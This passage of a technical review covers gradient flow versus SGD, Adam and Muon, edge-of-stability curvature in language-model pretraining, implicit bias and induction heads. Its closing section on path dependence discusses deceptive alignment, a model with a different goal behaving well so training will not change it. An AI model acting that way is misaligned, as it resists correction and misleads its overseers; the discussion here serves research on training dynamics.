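Training longer, for 5,000 passes at the low learning rate, left the gap for SGD almost unchanged. To explain this, Das and colleagues estimate how fast each part of a training recipe changes a quantity like u² − v². Minibatch noise changes it by a fraction of order η²/b per step, where b is the batch size, and weight decay of strength ζ changes it by a fraction of order ηζ. Adam, which breaks the conservation law, changes it by order η.

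For SGD with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, the noise terms total 0.0007 over 300 passes and 0.012 over 5,000. With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, they total 4.7, and the gap falls to 9.7 points. Weight decay follows the same pattern. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a total of 0.94 leaves a gap of 17.4 points, and a total of 4.7 leaves less than one point. Das and colleagues prove these rates for linear networks and use them only as a guide for the ResNets.

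The explanation is weakest for Adam, because training can break a conservation law and still reach a solution that depends on the initial weights. In the two-weight model, for example, Adam's sign flow ends near (3.30, 0.30) when it starts at (3, 0), but near (1.03, 0.98) when it starts at (0.1, 0.05).

Batch normalisation may contribute to the gap for SGD. If the network's output does not depend on the length of a weight vector w, the gradient is inversely proportional to that length, and the flow turns the vector at a speed proportional to 1/‖w‖². Weights that are 25 times larger then turn 625 times more slowly, and training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 compensates for only a factor of 17. When Das and colleagues used layer normalisation, as transformers do, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

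These results limit what we can conclude from theorems that assume small starting weights, such as those on gradual rank increase and on the nuclear norm. In training that resembles the flow, the scale of the starting weights matters, so the theorems apply only to runs that start small enough. With Adam or enough weight decay, accuracy barely depends on this scale, but that does not mean that every run ends at the solution the flow reaches from a small start. In the two-weight model, weight decay does lead every run to that solution, because it drives u² − v² to zero. There is no comparable argument for Adam.

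Das and colleagues compared accuracy and the overall size of the weights, but two networks can match on both and still compute different functions. They did not test transformers, and they list language-model pretraining among the most pressing extensions of their work. The nanoGPT test of the conservation laws does not fill this gap because it used plain SGD without weight decay.

### Minibatches and the stability threshold

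In full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there. With minibatches it settles lower, and the smaller the batch, the lower it settles. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different measure of curvature that does settle at 2/η, which they call Batch Sharpness. Let g be the gradient of a random batch and H the Hessian of that batch's loss. Then

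Batch Sharpness = (average of gᵀHg) / (average of ‖g‖²)

where both averages run over all possible batches. To second order, a step of −ηg changes the loss of the batch that produced it by −η‖g‖² + (η²/2)gᵀHg. The average of this change is zero when Batch Sharpness equals 2/η. Above that value, a typical step overshoots on its own batch.

For example, suppose a single weight w has the loss ½w² on one training example and (3/2)w² on another. The sharpness of the average loss is 2. With batches of one example, Batch Sharpness is (1³ + 3³)/(1² + 3²) = 2.8. At η = 0.9, full-batch gradient descent multiplies w by −0.8 at each step and converges. SGD multiplies w by 0.1 or −1.7, so the average of w² over runs grows by 45 per cent per step. In most runs w still shrinks, because one step on each example multiplies it by −0.17, but a few steps in a row on the second example produce a large jump.

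Andreyev and Beneventano saw such jumps in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Batch Sharpness settled at 2/η for a range of step sizes η and batch sizes, with occasional spikes after several unusually sharp batches in a row. SGD with a fixed step also wobbles around any minimum, even a flat one, because the batches differ. To distinguish this harmless wobble from instability, they raised the step size or reduced the batch size mid-run. The loss spiked only if Batch Sharpness had already reached 2/η.

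*SGD at the Edge of Stability* derives how far the ordinary sharpness stays below the threshold. In the feedback loop described in the previous section, the squared oscillation must average 2P/‖∇S‖², where P is the rate at which the flow would raise the sharpness S. Noise adds η²σ² to the squared oscillation at every step, where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in the steepest direction. The oscillation must therefore shrink by the same amount through the curvature, which requires a sharpness of about

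2/η − ησ²‖∇S‖²/(4P)

σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size, so doubling the batch halves the difference if the other quantities stay the same. The derivation treats fluctuations in the oscillation and the sharpness as independent. Its predictions agreed with measurements on fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

Momentum lowers the level at which Batch Sharpness settles for small batches and raises it for large ones. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds levels of 2(1 − β)/η and 2(1 + β)/η respectively, where β is the momentum coefficient. The small-batch level is the same as for plain SGD with step size η/(1 − β), which is the effective step size of momentum in the small-step limit. For β = 0.9, the two levels are 0.2/η and 3.8/η, so a small-batch run can become unstable at a curvature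 19 times lower than a large-batch run.

### Curvature in language-model pretraining

Computing the sharpness of a large model takes many products with its Hessian. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) instead uses the "critical sharpness", which is 2 divided by the smallest step size along the current update direction that would raise the loss. Computing it takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

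In GPT-style models trained with AdamW, critical sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed slightly below the stability threshold while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. Kalra and colleagues then measured published checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. After an early drop, critical sharpness rose for the rest of pretraining as the learning rate fell. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds a similar rise in five language models using a rougher measure, how much a model's predictions change after adding random noise to its weights.

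In the small-step limit, flow time is the sum of the step sizes, so a learning-rate schedule only changes how quickly training moves along the same path. At the edge of stability, the learning rate also limits the curvature, so the schedule changes the path too.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested for the edge of stability at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and added just enough upward curvature to cancel the negative curvature. They then simulated the optimiser on this loss at a range of learning rates. Training is at the edge of stability if the simulation starts to diverge at about the learning rate in use.

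Training was at the edge of stability at many checkpoints, but not all. In the smallest model, it was there for much of the run with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, and much less often with 256. Training also left the edge after a large enough drop in the learning rate, and in some runs it did not return. With a very high peak learning rate of 0.04, the simulation diverged at about a tenth of the learning rate in use. Cai and colleagues call this an extremely unstable regime beyond the edge of stability, and such runs ended with a higher loss.

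Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, reached a different conclusion from Cai and colleagues about small batches. They trained a model with 150 million weights at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024, and varied both the batch size and the learning rate in their simulations. They found that training ran close to instability at every batch size. The step size caused this with large batches, as in full-batch training, while noise was the main cause with small and medium ones. They argue that Cai and colleagues could not separate the two causes because they varied only the learning rate. The studies also remove negative curvature differently, and Meterez and colleagues excluded the one per cent of sequences with the most extreme curvature, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

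In Elkabetz and Cohen's bound, negative curvature amplifies the gap between gradient flow and gradient descent. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout pretraining, but after the warm-up its magnitude was at most a tenth of the largest positive curvature. Meterez and colleagues, who also measured curvature after Adam's rescaling, found negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the positive ones for batches of 64, and much larger for batches of 1,024. They suspect that these come from neurons that almost never activate, for which Adam's denominator shrinks almost to zero. No one has evaluated the bound for a language model.

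Meterez and colleagues also tested how long a model behaves like its linear approximation, in which the outputs depend linearly on the weights. Late in training, the approximation predicted the fall in the loss to within 10 per cent for up to a tenth of the whole run, the longest period they tested. From the checkpoint at 10 per cent of training, it was accurate for at most 0.3 per cent of the run, so linear theories are least reliable early in training.

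*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar measurements for Muon in models with 22 million to 1 billion weights. Without momentum, a measure of curvature suited to Muon's updates approached 2/η, and the average step left the loss almost unchanged. But consecutive updates were nearly perpendicular. In the model with 130 million weights, their median cosine was between −0.05 and −0.03, whereas bouncing back and forth would give −1. With the usual momentum of 0.95, the median cosine was 0.71, so consecutive updates pointed in broadly the same direction. Larger batches moved the cosine closer to −1.

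Central flow and rod flow assume an oscillation that repeats every two steps, so these measurements are evidence against applying them to Muon with ordinary batches. Chen and colleagues trained with one random seed per setting and did not test either model directly.

No one has computed the gradient flow of a large language model to compare it with the model's actual training run. The transformer in the 2021 comparison had two layers, and its training path diverged from the gradient flow almost immediately.

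### The margins that Adam and Muon favour

On linearly separable data, gradient descent and SGD with any batch size converge to the same linear classifier direction as gradient flow, the one with the largest margin for a given Euclidean length of the weights. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) contrasts this with full-batch Adam, which maximises the margin for a given size of the largest weight. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) cites a proof that Muon maximises the margin for a given spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix, and studies when this no longer holds.

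The diagonal attention example from earlier, with margin 2b₁ + b₂, shows how much this can matter. For each measure of size, the table gives the smallest entries (b₁, b₂) with a margin of 1.

| Measure of size | Training that favours it | (b₁, b₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | Gradient descent, merged key-query matrix | (0.4, 0.2) |
| Nuclear norm | Gradient flow, separate keys and queries | (0.5, 0) |
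| Largest entry | Full-batch Adam, merged matrix | (0.33, 0.33) |
| Spectral norm | Full-batch Muon, merged matrix | (0.33, 0.33) |

Using separate key and query matrices does not change the result for Adam or Muon in this example. If all weights start small and positive, each full-batch update without momentum adds nearly the same amount to every diagonal entry of both matrices, so b₁ and b₂ end up equal. The theorem that attention favours a low nuclear norm therefore does not extend to these optimisers.

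The earlier result that Adam favours the same margin as gradient descent depends on the constant ε in Adam's denominator. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reports the objection that ε is usually negligible throughout a real run, and that analyses without it therefore match practice more closely.

Minibatches can also change which solution Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* proves that, on data made of scaled random signs, Adam converges to the same direction as gradient descent if it processes one example at a time in a fixed cycle, but not if it uses the full batch. Each example's gradient has the same size in every coordinate on such data, so per-sample Adam divides all coordinates by the same number.

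These theorems do not fit language-model pretraining well. They require a training loss that can approach zero, but the same words can have several continuations, so even a perfect model of the text has a positive loss. No one has measured which margin, if any, pretraining with Adam or Muon favours at scale.

### Learning in stages

Full-batch Muon equalises the singular values of each update, so it learns features in parallel instead of in saddle-to-saddle stages. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows for deep linear networks that small batches can make Muon learn features sequentially. When the minibatch noise is much larger than the gradient, Muon's average update becomes roughly proportional to the gradient.

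In one dimension, Muon's operation is the sign function. For a gradient g plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10g, the average sign is about 0.08. If the gradient doubles and the noise stays the same, the average sign doubles to about 0.16. Without noise, it would be 1 in both cases. Noise can therefore make Muon behave more like gradient flow, as it can with Adam.

Whether learning in stages helps depends on the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* finds that SGD generalises better than Muon when a task depends on the dominant features of the data. Earlier studies found Muon better on data in which some patterns are rare.

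No one has tested whether the pretraining of a large language model passes near a series of saddles. The best-documented sudden change is the appearance of induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 million to 350 million weights on web text and also used published checkpoints of models with up to 7 billion. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how strongly any head attended from a token to the one that had followed its first occurrence. A simple formula predicted when this score began to rise:

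number of updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The correlation between predicted and observed timing, counted in tokens, was 0.986. Model size made no significant difference. Repeating six of the settings with two more random seeds gave nearly the same timing.

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that the induction head forms after about 2,800 updates with a batch size of 16 and about 780 with a batch size of 512. The larger batch needs fewer updates but about nine times as many tokens. Gradient flow on the average loss does not depend on batch size, so at equal learning rates it would predict the same number of updates for both. The formula also has no term for the learning rate, which is needed to convert updates into flow time.

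The induction head formed earlier in training when sequences were longer, whereas Muşat and colleagues proved that in their recall task the delay before it forms grows with the square of the context length. The two results are compatible because the recall task has one query per sequence. A language model predicts every token, so a longer sequence also provides more predictions per update.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied how many of the training texts contained repeated word pairs. More repetition made the score rise faster and end higher, but it did not change when the rise began. The theorem on block-list tasks, in which repetition multiplies the induction head's gradient, explains the steeper rise better than it explains the unchanged timing.

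### Path dependence

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals, have debated how much a model's training history matters. They define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes in training can alter how the final model behaves in situations unlike its training data, whereas when it is low, most variants of the training process lead to the same behaviour.

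The degree of path dependence matters for arguments about which goals a model acquires. Suppose two goals, such as helping users and getting high ratings from them, produce the same behaviour in training and so the same loss. If path dependence is low, one can ignore the order of events and ask which goal training favours overall, for example because it is simpler to represent. If it is high, the goal learned first matters, because once the model behaves well, no gradient remains to produce the other goal. Arguments about deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal behaves well so that training will not change it, often depend on which case is assumed.

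The degree of path dependence also affects what developers can do. Tests and corrections in the middle of training are more useful if the properties they find or change persist. Low path dependence would make results at different companies more alike, and would make the final model easier to predict from general biases, such as a bias toward simplicity. The researchers who set out the distinction did not take a position on whether path dependence is high or low. They divided the question into narrower ones, such as how much runs with different random seeds differ and whether circuits that form early survive.

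One sceptic expected almost no path dependence in most current architectures, because independent training runs replicate each other so well. The reply was that one outcome can dominate among random starts and still be easy to avoid deliberately. If only one random start in 10¹⁵ leads elsewhere, reaching that other outcome takes about 50 bits of selection, since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. A simple intervention can supply that much. The example was a two-layer network on toy data, trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights and then without it. For at least 5,000 steps, its decision boundary remained different from that of a network never trained with the penalty. The sceptic accepted the point but did not want to call it path dependence, because the path hardly matters across ordinary runs.

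Gradient-flow results are relevant to both sides of this exchange, because a theorem that holds generically describes what happens from random starts but does not rule out a different outcome after a deliberate change. On the alternating two-symbol Markov chain, for example, standard initialisation leads to a bad local minimum, but starting one weight about 50 standard deviations from its usual value leads to the best solution. The map of three competing induction circuits also shows that the starting weights can determine which mechanism forms. In the block-list tasks, memorising common pairs early in training delays the formation of the induction head.

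How long an early change lasts depends on the rest of the training recipe. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) first trained language models on a small amount of natural language, then pretrained them and compared them with models that started from random weights. The models trained first on natural language had 45 per cent lower perplexity after 10 million words of pretraining, but only 1 per cent lower after 300 million. Most of the advantage came from one induction circuit. Copying that circuit into a randomly initialised model reproduced about 80 per cent of the advantage at 30 million words. Although the advantage faded, the early circuit determined where the later induction heads formed.

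In this case the training history had little lasting effect on performance but did change the internal arrangement. Such differences matter for goals only if they change behaviour outside the training data, and perplexity on ordinary text does not measure that.

Gradient flow is deterministic, so it can inform only the part of the debate about starting weights and training data, not the part about minibatch order. It can show how large a region of starting weights leads to each solution, and whether learning one mechanism delays another. Its predictions about lasting effects can fail under Adam, weight decay or a learning rate at the edge of stability. None of the models that theorists have solved represents goals, so applying these results to goals relies on analogy.
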